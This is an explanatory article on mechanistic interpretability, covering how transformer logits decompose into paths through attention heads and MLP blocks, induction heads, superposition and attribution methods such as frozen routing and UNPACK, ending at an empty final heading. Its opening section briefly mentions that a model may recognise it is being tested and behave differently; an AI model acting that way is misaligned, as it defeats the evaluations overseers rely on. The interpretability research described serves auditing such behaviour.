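# Decomposing a Transformer into Paths Between Interpretable Components, and the Limits of Doing So

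## The parts of a transformer and what makes a part interpretable

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Engineers choose the network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does with a given text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work back from the weights to a description of the computation that a person can follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Its approach starts with the parts engineers built into the network. Researchers work out what each part does, then trace the paths through which it affects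 other parts.

People want such a description because testing a model only from the outside can miss problems. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give the same answers on a test while one relies on a rule that generalises and the other on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Someone who knew the internal computation could predict failures that no test had triggered, or audit a model for processes hidden from view in its answers. They could also edit the model, such as by removing one piece of knowledge without damaging the rest. But Barez, Wu and colleagues warn that researchers can correctly identify a mechanism and still fail to control the behaviour it produces.

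### From tokens to logits

Most English speakers would complete the unfinished sentence "All's fair in love and" with "war". To process this text, GPT-2 small, a much-studied model that OpenAI released in 2019, first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. For each token, the model looks up a vector called the token's embedding, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. The sentence becomes a row of vectors, one for each token position.

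Those vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Each block computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them, so nothing replaces what was there before. The running total at each position is the residual stream. At the end of the stack it equals

x_final = x₀ + (the outputs of all attention heads) + (the outputs of all MLP blocks),

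where x₀ is the embedding and the heads are the units that make up the attention blocks. Researchers say that a block "reads from" the stream and "writes to" it. The words stand for multiplying the stream by a matrix and adding a vector to it.

One more matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector at "and" into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to sum to one. Because the unembedding is linear, it can act on each term of the sum separately. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) give the resulting equation, which writes a logit, such as the one for "war", as the sum of contributions from the embedding, every head and every MLP block. The expansion into paths starts from this equation.

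The equation leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream vector before it enters each block and the unembedding. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the effect of one component's output depends partly on all the others. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out, arguing that for any one input it amounts to a fixed rescaling that can be folded into the neighbouring weights.

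### Attention heads as separate parts

Attention blocks are the only place where information moves between token positions. Each block contains several heads that work in parallel (twelve in GPT-2 small). The usual textbook description makes the heads look less separate than they are. In it, each head produces a vector of 64 numbers, the block stacks the twelve vectors into one of 768, and a single output matrix W_O multiplies the stack, so W_O appears to blend the heads together.

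It only adds them up. Cut W_O into twelve slabs of 64 columns, one slab for each head. In a matrix product each column multiplies exactly one entry of the vector, so the columns in a head's slab meet only that head's result:

W_O [r₁; r₂; … ; r₁₂] = W_O¹r₁ + W_O²r₂ + … + W_O¹²r₁₂.

The left side is the textbook version, which engineers prefer because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. The right side is the same quantity written as twelve heads, each with its own output matrix and each adding to the stream separately. Deleting one head doesn't change the outputs of the other eleven in its block, but it can change the outputs of heads in later layers, because the stream they take as input has changed.

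In grouped-query attention, which some newer models such as Llama 3 use, several heads share some of their input weights. Each head has its own slice of the output matrix, so the attention layer's output is still the sum of the heads' outputs.

Inside a head, three matrices turn the stream at each position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i. It divides these scores by a constant and applies softmax. The resulting weights A_ij are the attention pattern, and they sum to one across the source positions j. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights and multiplies the average by its output matrix. Substituting the definitions into one another makes the intermediate vectors disappear:

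score(i, j) = x_iᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) x_j / √d_head

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

Only two products of weights remain. The QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, determines which positions a head attends to. The OV matrix, W_O W_V, determines what the head reads from a position and how that changes the destination. Elhage and colleagues call these products the QK and OV circuits, though "circuit" more often means a set of components behind some behaviour. They stress that the two jobs are separable. Once the attention weight on a source position is fixed, what the head adds from that position to the destination depends only on the source.

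*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies a head in GPT-2 small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), whose behaviour on the example sentence illustrates both matrices. Earlier components raise the score of "love" as the next word, a crude guess that a word already in the text will be repeated. The query at "and" therefore partly encodes "love" as the leading prediction, and it matches the key at the position of "love", so the head is said to attend to "love". Its OV matrix then converts the information at that position into a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" relatively more likely.

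McDougall and colleagues checked part of this account from the weights, without running the model. They multiplied out the QK matrix into a table with a row for each token the model might be predicting and a column for each token that might appear earlier in the text. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry was in the column for the same token. In a similar table for the OV matrix, 84.70% of tokens were among the ten whose logits the head lowers most when it attends to them. Both tables assume that each position carries information about only one token, which is not true when the model runs on real text.

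### MLP blocks

An MLP block handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the long vector after the nonlinear step are the neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the block adds up those vectors, each scaled by how active its neuron is. Ferrando and colleagues describe this as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies what to write when a pattern is detected. Since an MLP block is a sum of smaller pieces, an analyst can treat either the block or the neuron as the part.

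According to Elhage and colleagues, MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They had little success in understanding these blocks and mostly analyzed small attention-only models. They called this a major weakness of their work. One obstacle was the nonlinear step, which prevents multiplying straight through the block as one can with the OV matrix. The other was that they could seldom find a hypothesis about what a neuron did.

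### Two assumptions of different kinds

Explaining a model through its components rests on two assumptions. The first is that component outputs add in the residual stream. In a standard transformer this holds by construction, for every input and every setting of the weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. Additivity therefore guarantees that the residual stream can be broken down into component outputs, but not that those outputs are interpretable.

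It also depends on the architecture, which some laboratories have begun to change. The *DeepSeek-V4* technical report (2026) describes a residual stream widened into several parallel streams, with learned matrices that mix them between layers. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model of this type and noted that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes another design, called attention residuals, in which each block reads a weighted mix of the outputs of earlier layers and softmax attention computes the weights.

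These changes complicate the accounting but mostly leave it possible. If an analyst records the mixing weights that a model used on one input and holds them fixed, the streams are again weighted sums of earlier outputs. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* points out that, in the variant it proposes, each block's input still splits exactly into contributions from every earlier block.

The other assumption is that each head or MLP block has a role that a person can state. Nothing in the architecture makes this true. Training adjusts whatever weights reduce the whole model's prediction error, and no part of the standard procedure favours heads with a single job. Engineers split attention into heads for performance and speed, so it would be a coincidence if a trained model divided its work along the same lines. The assumption is empirical, and it may hold for some components and fail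 for others. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) already rejects it as a general rule, stating that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers.

### Roles and labels

Whether it is useful to decompose a transformer into paths between interpretable components depends on what counts as interpretable. A researcher can easily look at a head's attention pattern on twenty sentences, notice that it often attends to names, and call it a name head. Such labels can be fragile even when a fixed rule assigns them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) sorted heads in several language models into roles by their attention statistics, and halving or doubling the cut-off values changed between 7% and 35% of the labels. The study also chose its inputs carefully, because a head's apparent role depends on the kind of text it receives.

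By a more useful standard, a component is interpretable if we can describe when it acts and what effect it has. The description should also predict the component's behaviour on inputs that weren't used to write the description, and the effects of interventions. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron for the colour blue. It should be active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing its activity by hand should push the model's output towards or away from blue things.

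L10H7 shows the distance between a label and a role. Researchers had already met heads of its kind in narrow experiments. In sentences about who gave what to whom they called them "negative name movers", and in repeated sequences of tokens "anti-induction heads". Both names fitted the data behind them. McDougall and colleagues proposed one rule to cover both: if earlier components predict a token that has already appeared, the head suppresses it. They then tested the rule on OpenWebText, a large collection of ordinary web text that imitates GPT-2's training data. They stripped the head of everything except the two mechanisms they had described, and measured how far the model's predictions moved. For comparison they replaced the head's direct effect on the output with its average. The score was

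effect explained = 1 − (shift with only the described mechanisms kept) / (shift with the direct effect averaged out),

and it came to 76.9%.

This result is strong but partial. The description leaves nearly a quarter of the effect unexplained, and the rule does not predict exactly when suppression will begin or how strong it will be. McDougall and colleagues believed theirs was the most complete account yet of a component in a language model, and it covers one of the 144 heads in a very small model. Interpretability in this sense is a matter of degree, and explaining even one component well takes a lot of work.

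### Polysemanticity and superposition

A component is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things, or does different jobs on different inputs. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the weight matrices of attention head 9.6 into separate directions and finds that different directions serve different functions. One relates to how prominent an entity is in the text, and another to the start of a sequence. Such a head can still be described by listing its jobs, but a longer path through it has no single meaning, and what passes along that path on one sentence may have nothing to do with what passes on the next. Jobs that seem unrelated may still have something in common, however. Suppressing names and breaking off repeated sequences also looked like two jobs until someone found the rule that joined them.

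One proposed explanation for much of this is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, a two-dimensional space can hold three concepts, each a direction at 120 degrees to the other two. When only the first concept is present, at strength 1, a measurement along its own direction gives 1, and measurements along the other two give −½. A later component that ignores negative values will therefore detect only the first concept. When two concepts are present, each measures only ½, so the scheme works well only if concepts rarely occur together. The horizontal axis, inspected alone, looks polysemantic because it responds to all three concepts.

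Elhage and colleagues had a reason to expect superposition in the residual stream. Each MLP block has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. But superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give every concept its own.

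## Paths as terms of an expanded sum

The sum of component outputs has one term for each head, but it does not show where a head got the information it wrote. A head in the second layer reads a residual stream that includes the first layer's outputs, so part of its output derives from them. Path expansion separates these parts by multiplying out the model's equation until each term corresponds to a single path from an input token to the logits.

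Suppose a network has two layers and its stream is a single number. The first layer adds 0.5 times whatever it reads, and the second adds 0.2 times whatever it reads. An input of 1 becomes 1.5 and then 1.8. Multiplying out gives the same total in four pieces:

(1 + 0.5)(1 + 0.2) = 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1

The 1 is the input, which bypassed both layers. The 0.5 comes from the path through the first layer only, the 0.2 from the path through the second only, and the 0.1 from the path through both. The second layer's total output is 0.3, which the expansion splits into 0.2 from the input and 0.1 from the first layer's output.

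Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) applied this picture to image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, a year before the transformer appeared. Each block in these networks adds its output to a running sum, so a path can go through a block or skip it, and n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Deleting a block removes half of them. In a trained 110-layer network, deleting almost any single block had no noticeable effect on performance, while deleting any layer from a conventional network reduced its accuracy to chance. Veit and colleagues compared the paths to an ensemble of separate models. The comparison is loose because the paths share parameters, as Dherin and Munn (2025) point out in *On residual network depth*.

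The blocks in those classifiers are nonlinear, so their outputs do not split into one term per path. Attention layers come closer to splitting this way. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that the output of a network built only from attention layers is a sum over sequences of heads. Elhage and colleagues credit that paper with deriving the same structure, and their own contribution was to use the terms to work out what a trained model had learned.

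### Expanding zero layers and one layer

The simplest transformer has no layers at all. Let t_i be a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a 1 at the token in position i. The embedding matrix W_E turns this list into a stream vector, and the unembedding W_U turns the vector directly into logits:

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i

The product W_U W_E is a table with a column for each current token and a row for each possible next token. Because no information moves between positions, the model can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning which tokens tend to follow which. The same product appears in the expansion of every larger transformer, where it is called the direct path. There it tends to represent whatever the other paths don't capture, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

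Adding an attention layer brings in a complication, because the attention patterns themselves depend on the text. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs. On the first run, an analyst records every attention pattern. On the second, the analyst forces the model to use the recorded patterns. Each head a is now a linear operation: it averages over source positions with fixed weights and multiplies by its OV matrix. If the letter a also stands for that operation, the layer turns the stream x into (1 + Σ_a a)x, and the model multiplies out just as the numbers did:

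logits = W_U (1 + Σ_a a) W_E t = W_U W_E t + Σ_a W_U a W_E t

This is the direct path plus one term for each head. At position i, the term for head a is

Σ_j A_ij (W_U W_OV W_E) t_j,

where W_OV is short for the head's OV matrix, W_O W_V. The product in brackets is another table of token pairs. It gives the amount that a source token, if it received all of the head's attention, would add to the logit of each possible next token. The head's QK matrix expands in the same way into W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, a table of attention scores for every pair of current token and source token.

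### Skip-trigrams

A one-layer term therefore involves three tokens: an earlier source token, the current token, and a candidate for the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens may stand between the source and the current token. Large entries in the two tables identify the skip-trigrams a head has learned. One they found is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", where "K" and "nes" together begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

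Most of the heads copied earlier text. The tokeniser often has a single token for a name with a space in front of it, such as " Ralph", but splits the name into "R" and "alph" when the space is missing. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". Elhage and colleagues counted copying heads using the eigenvalues of each head's expanded OV table. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some group of tokens raises the logits of that same group. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree. The measure is imperfect because a head's table can have only positive eigenvalues even if the head lowers the logits of some tokens when it attends to them.

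The tables also explain a kind of mistake. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". "In" and "at" each give half of the head's attention to "keep", and the OV table has entries of 4 from "keep" to "mind" and from "keep" to "bay". After either preposition, the head adds 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", so it also raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The head can't avoid this, because its effect is the product of one number that depends on the source and current tokens and another that depends on the source and next tokens, and neither number depends on all three.

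Elhage and colleagues saw such errors frequently. They suspected that the arrangement still helped the model overall, but did not measure how much harm the errors did. Other paths can offset an error. For instance, the direct path could make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so in every text, not only when "keep" appears earlier.

### Do the terms add up, stand alone and make sense?

Elhage and colleagues claim that each path term is tractable to understand, that an analyst can reason about it independently, and that the terms add up to the model's behaviour. The last claim is the most secure, because with the attention patterns fixed, the terms sum exactly to the logits of a simplified attention-only model. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that layer normalisation, which they leave out, makes it hard to compare the sizes of terms that pass through different layers.

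The sum also gives logits, not probabilities. Adding 2 to the logit of "mind" multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 1% to about 7% and a probability of 50% to about 88%. The same term can therefore change the probability by different amounts, depending on what the other paths contribute.

This makes it risky to reason about a term on its own. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP block and no normalisation, then split its logits into a direct path, an attention path and an MLP path. In one example, the text so far ends in the "IN" of "ACETYLCHOLINE", and the correct next token is "E". The highest-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. "E" has the highest total because it is the only continuation that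 scores fairly high on all three.

Terms can also cancel. Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP block with a transcoder, a wide, sparsely active layer trained to imitate the block with more interpretable units. One unit was active on line breaks in repeated blocks of code. Its largest positive direct weights came from the token's position, which suggested that the unit responded to position. But position information also reached the unit through attention with the opposite sign, and the two inputs summed to a roughly constant value. Someone reading either path alone would have misunderstood what activated the unit.

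Elhage and colleagues recognized a related problem. A head may have a zero entry for a token pair only because another head already attends to the relevant token and performs the same function. In that case, the zero results from how training distributed functions among the heads, and it doesn't show that the model ignores the pair.

Whether the terms are tractable depends on how much an analyst must hold in mind. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's expanded OV table has about 2.5 billion entries (50,000 × 50,000). Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. An analyst can look up any entry and know what it means, and the algorithm is no mystery, but the table is too large to hold in mind and nobody has yet found a good summary of it.

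Training also did not set all those entries separately. A head with 64-dimensional values passes everything through 64 numbers, so its OV table is the product of a 50,000 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 50,000 matrix, which together contain 6.4 million numbers. Changing one entry of the table generally changes many others, so some entries may be side effects of setting others.

For example, Turner and colleagues found that the largest entry for "IN" in their model's direct path was for "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that entry affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. They call such entries interference weights and attribute them to passing many connections through a narrow residual stream. Entry size was therefore a poor guide to importance, although the largest entries were sometimes useful.

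Turner and colleagues also tested how much of the expansion they could remove. Multiplying out the tables had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million entries. They ranked the entries by their estimated effect on the model's output probabilities and removed the lowest-ranked 70%. This raised the loss, the training measure of prediction error, by only about 0.01 from 3.38. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original parameter count, badly damaged the model. In a random sample, 47.6% of entries helped on average, and those that passed a significance test still made up tens of percent of the sample. That leaves tens of millions of useful entries to interpret in a one-layer model, so a path term is not yet easy to understand as a whole, even though its individual entries are.

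### Two layers and three kinds of composition

With a second layer of heads, labelled b, the expansion gains a new kind of term:

(1 + Σ_b b)(1 + Σ_a a) = 1 + Σ_a a + Σ_b b + Σ_b Σ_a ba

As before, W_U goes on the left of every term and W_E on the right. The single-head terms have the same form as in a one-layer model. Each product ba describes a path on which head a moves information to some position and head b then moves it on. This is V-composition, in which head b reads head a's output as part of its value.

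The pair acts like one head with its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix:

A_ba = A_b A_a, W_OV,ba = W_OV,b W_OV,a

Elhage and colleagues call a path through two attention heads a virtual attention head. If head b gives 0.8 of its attention to a middle position, and head a at that position gives 0.5 of its attention to an earlier token, this route contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the virtual head's attention to that token. Two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads attending to the previous token but none attending two back, and suggested that virtual heads might already supply that information. They also imagined more abstract combinations, such as joining "attend to the subject" with "attend to the previous clause".

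A second-layer head can also use earlier outputs in deciding where to attend. Let x_i be the embedding at position i, let a_i be what first-layer head a wrote there, and let W be the QK matrix of a second-layer head. Both sides of its attention score now contain a sum. Leaving out the constant divisor, the score expands to

- x_iᵀ W x_j (embeddings only)
- \+ Σ_a a_iᵀ W x_j (Q-composition)
- \+ Σ_a x_iᵀ W a_j (K-composition)
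- \+ Σ_a Σ_a′ a_iᵀ W a′_j (both at once)

In Q-composition, an earlier head's output changes the later head's query, and so affects what that head attends to from the current position. In K-composition, it changes the later head's keys, and so affects which queries a source position matches. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the three categories to choose which connections to ablate in a two-layer model that completes sentences about who gave what to whom.

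V-composition produces virtual heads because two successive movements of information combine into one linear operation. Q- and K-composition do not, because they affect attention scores, which pass through softmax before the resulting weights multiply the values. In the expansion of the logits, their effects are contained in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. An earlier head can therefore be essential to a prediction without appearing on any large path in that expansion.

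### How an induction head works

Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer models, show this clearly. They continue patterns that have already occurred in the text. Suppose a passage contains the name "Vera Lund", each word being one token, and later reaches "Vera" again. An induction head raises the logit of "Lund". The minimal mechanism takes two heads:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Lund" attends to "Vera", one place back. It writes information about "Vera" into the stream at "Lund", where the embedding of "Lund" is also still present.
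2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, which is the later "Vera".
3. It computes a key at every earlier position. The key at "Lund" depends partly on what the previous-token head wrote there, so it encodes the fact that "Vera" came just before. This is K-composition.
4. The query and this key match, so the induction head gives most of its attention to "Lund".
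5. Its OV matrix copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "Lund".

The important term of the attention score is

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK,b W_OV,a W_E) t_{j−1}.

It compares the current token with the token before position j, although the head attends to position j itself. For the mechanism to work, the table in brackets must have high scores where the two tokens are the same.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Ordinary word statistics are no help with such text, yet the induction heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence. The researchers also examined the weights and found that both the matching table and the copying table had strongly positive eigenvalues in every induction head. They had selected these heads for the size of their K-composition, which does not determine its sign, so the selection did not guarantee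 this result.

The copying heads of a one-layer model use learned statistics to attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. An induction head instead uses the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. According to *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024), which cites a proof by Sanford and colleagues, a single standard transformer layer cannot implement an induction head. Trained induction heads can be more complex than the minimal version, and some also appear to match tokens further back.

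In this example, the path from "Lund" to the output goes through only one head. The previous-token head affects the prediction by shaping the induction head's attention pattern, so an analyst who froze the patterns and looked only at the path terms would miss its effect.

### How much composition the two-layer model uses

To find out which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues computed a composition score for each pair of first- and second-layer heads. For K-composition it is

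‖W_QK,b W_OV,a‖ / (‖W_QK,b‖ ‖W_OV,a‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when head b reads from the directions in the stream that head a writes to. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In the diagram they first published, the only significant composition was K-composition between one previous-token head and several induction heads. Most other heads seemed to be acting alone, as a larger collection of skip-trigrams.

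That picture was too simple because a software bug had affected the diagram, as co-author Chris Olah explained in a correction later added to the paper. To save time, the code had reordered the matrices in a product, which is valid when computing eigenvalues but not when computing this norm. The faulty score happened to respond strongly to the kind of composition that induction heads use and filtered out other kinds. The corrected diagram shows more composition overall. It still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

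The diagram was not their only evidence that virtual heads mattered little. Individual virtual heads might each be negligible and still matter together, so Elhage and colleagues devised a way to remove all paths above a given length. Nobody can do this by deleting a head, because every head lies on both short and long paths. Instead, their algorithm runs the model repeatedly on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
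2. Run it again with those patterns forced. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but add the output saved on the previous run. Record the loss, and repeat this step.

In the scalar network from earlier, both layers receive the original input of 1 on the run with zeros, so the saved outputs are 0.5 and 0.2, and the network's output is 1. The second run adds those saved values and gives 1.7, the total for paths through at most one layer. During that run the second layer receives 1.5, so its newly saved output is 0.3. The third run therefore gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8, which includes the path through both layers. Each run includes paths one layer longer than the run before, and the drop in loss between runs measures what those longer paths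 add.

In the two-layer attention-only model, virtual heads reduced the loss only slightly once the shorter paths were included. The single-head terms reduced it much more, especially those from the second layer. The software bug did not affect this result. But the result concerns only V-composition, because every run used attention patterns from the complete model. Any Q- or K-composition that shaped those patterns still had its full effect, even in the run that Elhage and colleagues credited to single heads.

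Using a different test, Dong and colleagues also found that short paths contributed most to performance. They trained small attention models with six layers and two or three heads per layer to memorise labels, sort letters and pick out the points on the outer boundary of a set. They then made predictions from random samples of paths, with every path in a sample the same length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths did little better than guessing.

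Dong and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason for this. Attention takes averages, so a path through many heads takes averages of averages, and the vectors at different positions become more and more alike. They proved that, under certain limits on the size of the weights, the differences between positions vanish extremely fast as depth increases if no paths skip layers. Their experiment is still weaker evidence about contributions than the rerunning method, because it tested whether a group of paths could solve the task alone. A path can help a correct prediction without being able to make it alone, as in the "ACETYLCHOLINE" example.

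### The number of paths

At each attention layer, a path can skip the layer or go through one of its H heads, so a model with L layers has (1 + H)ᴸ paths. Two layers of 8 heads give 81 paths, few enough for an analyst to inspect them all: the direct path, 16 paths through one head, and 64 through a head in each layer (virtual heads). Twelve layers of 12 heads, the size of GPT-2 small, give 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, even before counting routes through MLP blocks. This count includes only V-paths. The attention score of every head after the first layer also expands into a sum, with earlier heads contributing to both the query and the key.

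Dong and colleagues' formula for the number of paths through exactly l heads, C(L, l) Hˡ, explains this growth. In the twelve-layer case there are 144 paths through one head, 9,504 through two and 380,160 through three. More than three quarters of all paths go through eleven or twelve heads. If long paths contribute as little in large models as they did in these small ones, nearly all the terms could be ignored.

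The two-layer result is a weak basis for assuming so. Elhage and colleagues speculated that virtual heads may matter much more in larger models, partly because there are so many of them. A virtual head could also do a small job, such as checking nearby verbs to see whether a passage is in the past tense, without taking up a whole ordinary head. Their rerunning method would need only fourteen runs to cover every path length in a twelve-layer attention-only model. But it gives a single figure for all 9,504 two-head paths, so finding the ones that matter requires another method.

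## What a path contributes when the model is nonlinear

Path expansion gives an exact sum only because Elhage and colleagues left out MLP blocks and layer normalisation and froze the attention patterns. In a standard transformer, all three are nonlinear. When a block f is linear, f(a + b) equals f(a) + f(b), so its output splits into a part from path a and a part from path b. A nonlinear block's output can't be split this way.

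A single neuron is enough to show the problem. Its activation function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron has a bias of −1, and two paths each send it 0.6:

- both paths: ReLU(0.6 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.2
- either path alone: ReLU(0.6 − 1) = 0

The actual output is 0.2, but the two paths' contributions sum to 0 if we measure each path by what it produces alone, and to 0.4 if we measure it by how much the output drops when the path is removed.

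Softmax also prevents the effects of separate components on attention from simply adding. Suppose a head would divide its attention equally between two positions, but two earlier components each raise the first position's score by 1. Either increase alone would raise that position's attention from 0.50 to 0.73. Both together raise it to 0.88, whereas adding their separate effects would give 0.96.

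Layer normalisation also makes each component's effect depend on the others. When one component writes a larger vector, normalisation usually shrinks the other components' contributions to the next block's input.

### Frozen routing

The usual remedy, frozen routing, extends the two-run trick that Elhage and colleagues used for attention patterns. An analyst runs the model on a text and records the attention weights, the normalisation scales, and a gate for each neuron, which is the fraction of its input that the activation function let through. Holding these numbers fixed makes the rest of the model linear, so the path terms add up again.

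With ReLU, the gate is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The neuron in the example is active, so its output is 1 × (0.6 + 0.6 − 1). Frozen routing therefore assigns 0.6 to each path and −1 to the bias. Smoother activation functions work the same way. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and that factor is the gate.

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied this to Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other models with up to 70 billion parameters. With the routing frozen, each model reduced to one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduced the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million. But the match holds only for the text that supplied the frozen values, because a different text produces different gates and attention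 weights, and so different matrices.

The match also doesn't show that the credits are meaningful, because the recorded pieces must add up to the recorded output, just as 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 must equal 0.2. Frozen routing keeps the neuron's firing and each head's attention fixed, so it leaves out what caused them, such as the previous-token head's role in the "Vera Lund" example. In the neuron example, the credits suggest that removing one path would lower the output by 0.6, three times the whole output.

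### Direct logit attribution and information flow routes

Researchers used partly frozen models well before anyone froze a whole one. In direct logit attribution, they hold the final normalisation at its recorded scale and split a logit into contributions from each component, as in the equation for the logit of "war".

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared a head's contribution with its direct effect, which they measured by subtracting the head's output from the final stream vector and recomputing the normalisation. Across the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. They then fine-tuned the model to work with fixed scales instead of layer normalisation, and the gap fell to zero, as follows from the algebra. The fine-tuned model's loss was 3.08, slightly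 higher than the 3.01 of a control model that they fine-tuned with normalisation.

So freezing even one scale can badly misstate the size of a contribution, though the overall pattern of contributions may still be right. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year. They found that readings through the unembedding differed from measured direct effects only in magnitude.

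Direct logit attribution covers only the last step of a path. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace importance further back. They begin with the final stream vector and list the vectors that sum to it, treating attention weights as constants. The importance of an incoming vector z depends on how close it is to the total y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0),

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. They convert the proximities into shares that sum to one, keep the connections above a chosen threshold, and repeat the procedure on the vectors at the other end.

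This rule hides opposition between terms. If 5 and −2 sum to 3, their proximities are 1 and 0, so 5 gets all the importance. It also measures closeness to the whole stream vector rather than the effect on any particular next token, so the routes are the same whichever token an analyst wants to explain.

Its advantage is speed. Ferrando and Voita took 5 seconds to process a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated method based on patching (replacing a part's value with its value on another input). In GPT-2 small, on sentences about who gave what to whom, most of their routes ran through heads that patching had already identified. Several other heads also appeared on almost every prompt, but they disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for similar sentences in which no name repeats.

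### UNPACK

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, developed a method, UNPACK, that also gives credit for the routing. It relies on attention heads and MLP blocks having the same form:

output = φ(S) U

S is a list of scores, φ turns them into weights, and U is a list of vectors to add up using those weights. In a head, each entry in the lists is a source position, φ is softmax, and U holds the value vectors. In an MLP block, each entry is a neuron, φ is the activation function, and U holds the neurons' fixed output vectors. UNPACK works backwards from a single run of the model:

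1. Credit each component with its direct logit attribution for the chosen token.
2. Divide a component's credit among its entries. An entry's share depends on how far its weighted vector points towards the chosen token or, at later steps, along the output that the layer wrote. An entry that points the other way gets negative credit.
3. Divide a neuron's credit among the earlier components in proportion to what each added to the neuron's input.
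4. Divide a source position's credit into three equal parts, for the key, query and value branches. The key part goes to components that wrote at the source position, and the query part to components that wrote at the current position, in both cases according to their shares of the attention score. The value part goes to components that wrote at the source position, according to their shares of the value vector.
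5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all the credit reaches the token embeddings.

If the neuron in the earlier example has 0.2 of credit to pass back, each path gets 0.1, because UNPACK leaves out biases and the paths' inputs are equal.

Dividing each component's contribution by the total produces very large shares when the contributions nearly cancel. If two components add 1.0 and −0.9 to a neuron's input, the total is 0.1 and their shares are 10 and −9. Repeated over many layers, this can inflate credit enormously. Chen and colleagues therefore require the divisor to be at least 80% of the sum of absolute values. Here that minimum is 1.52, so the shares become 0.66 and −0.59. Without this minimum, UNPACK ranked input tokens no better than chance in a test on 15 prompts. But the new shares sum to only 0.07 instead of 1, so most of the credit is lost at that step.

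#### How well UNPACK's results hold up

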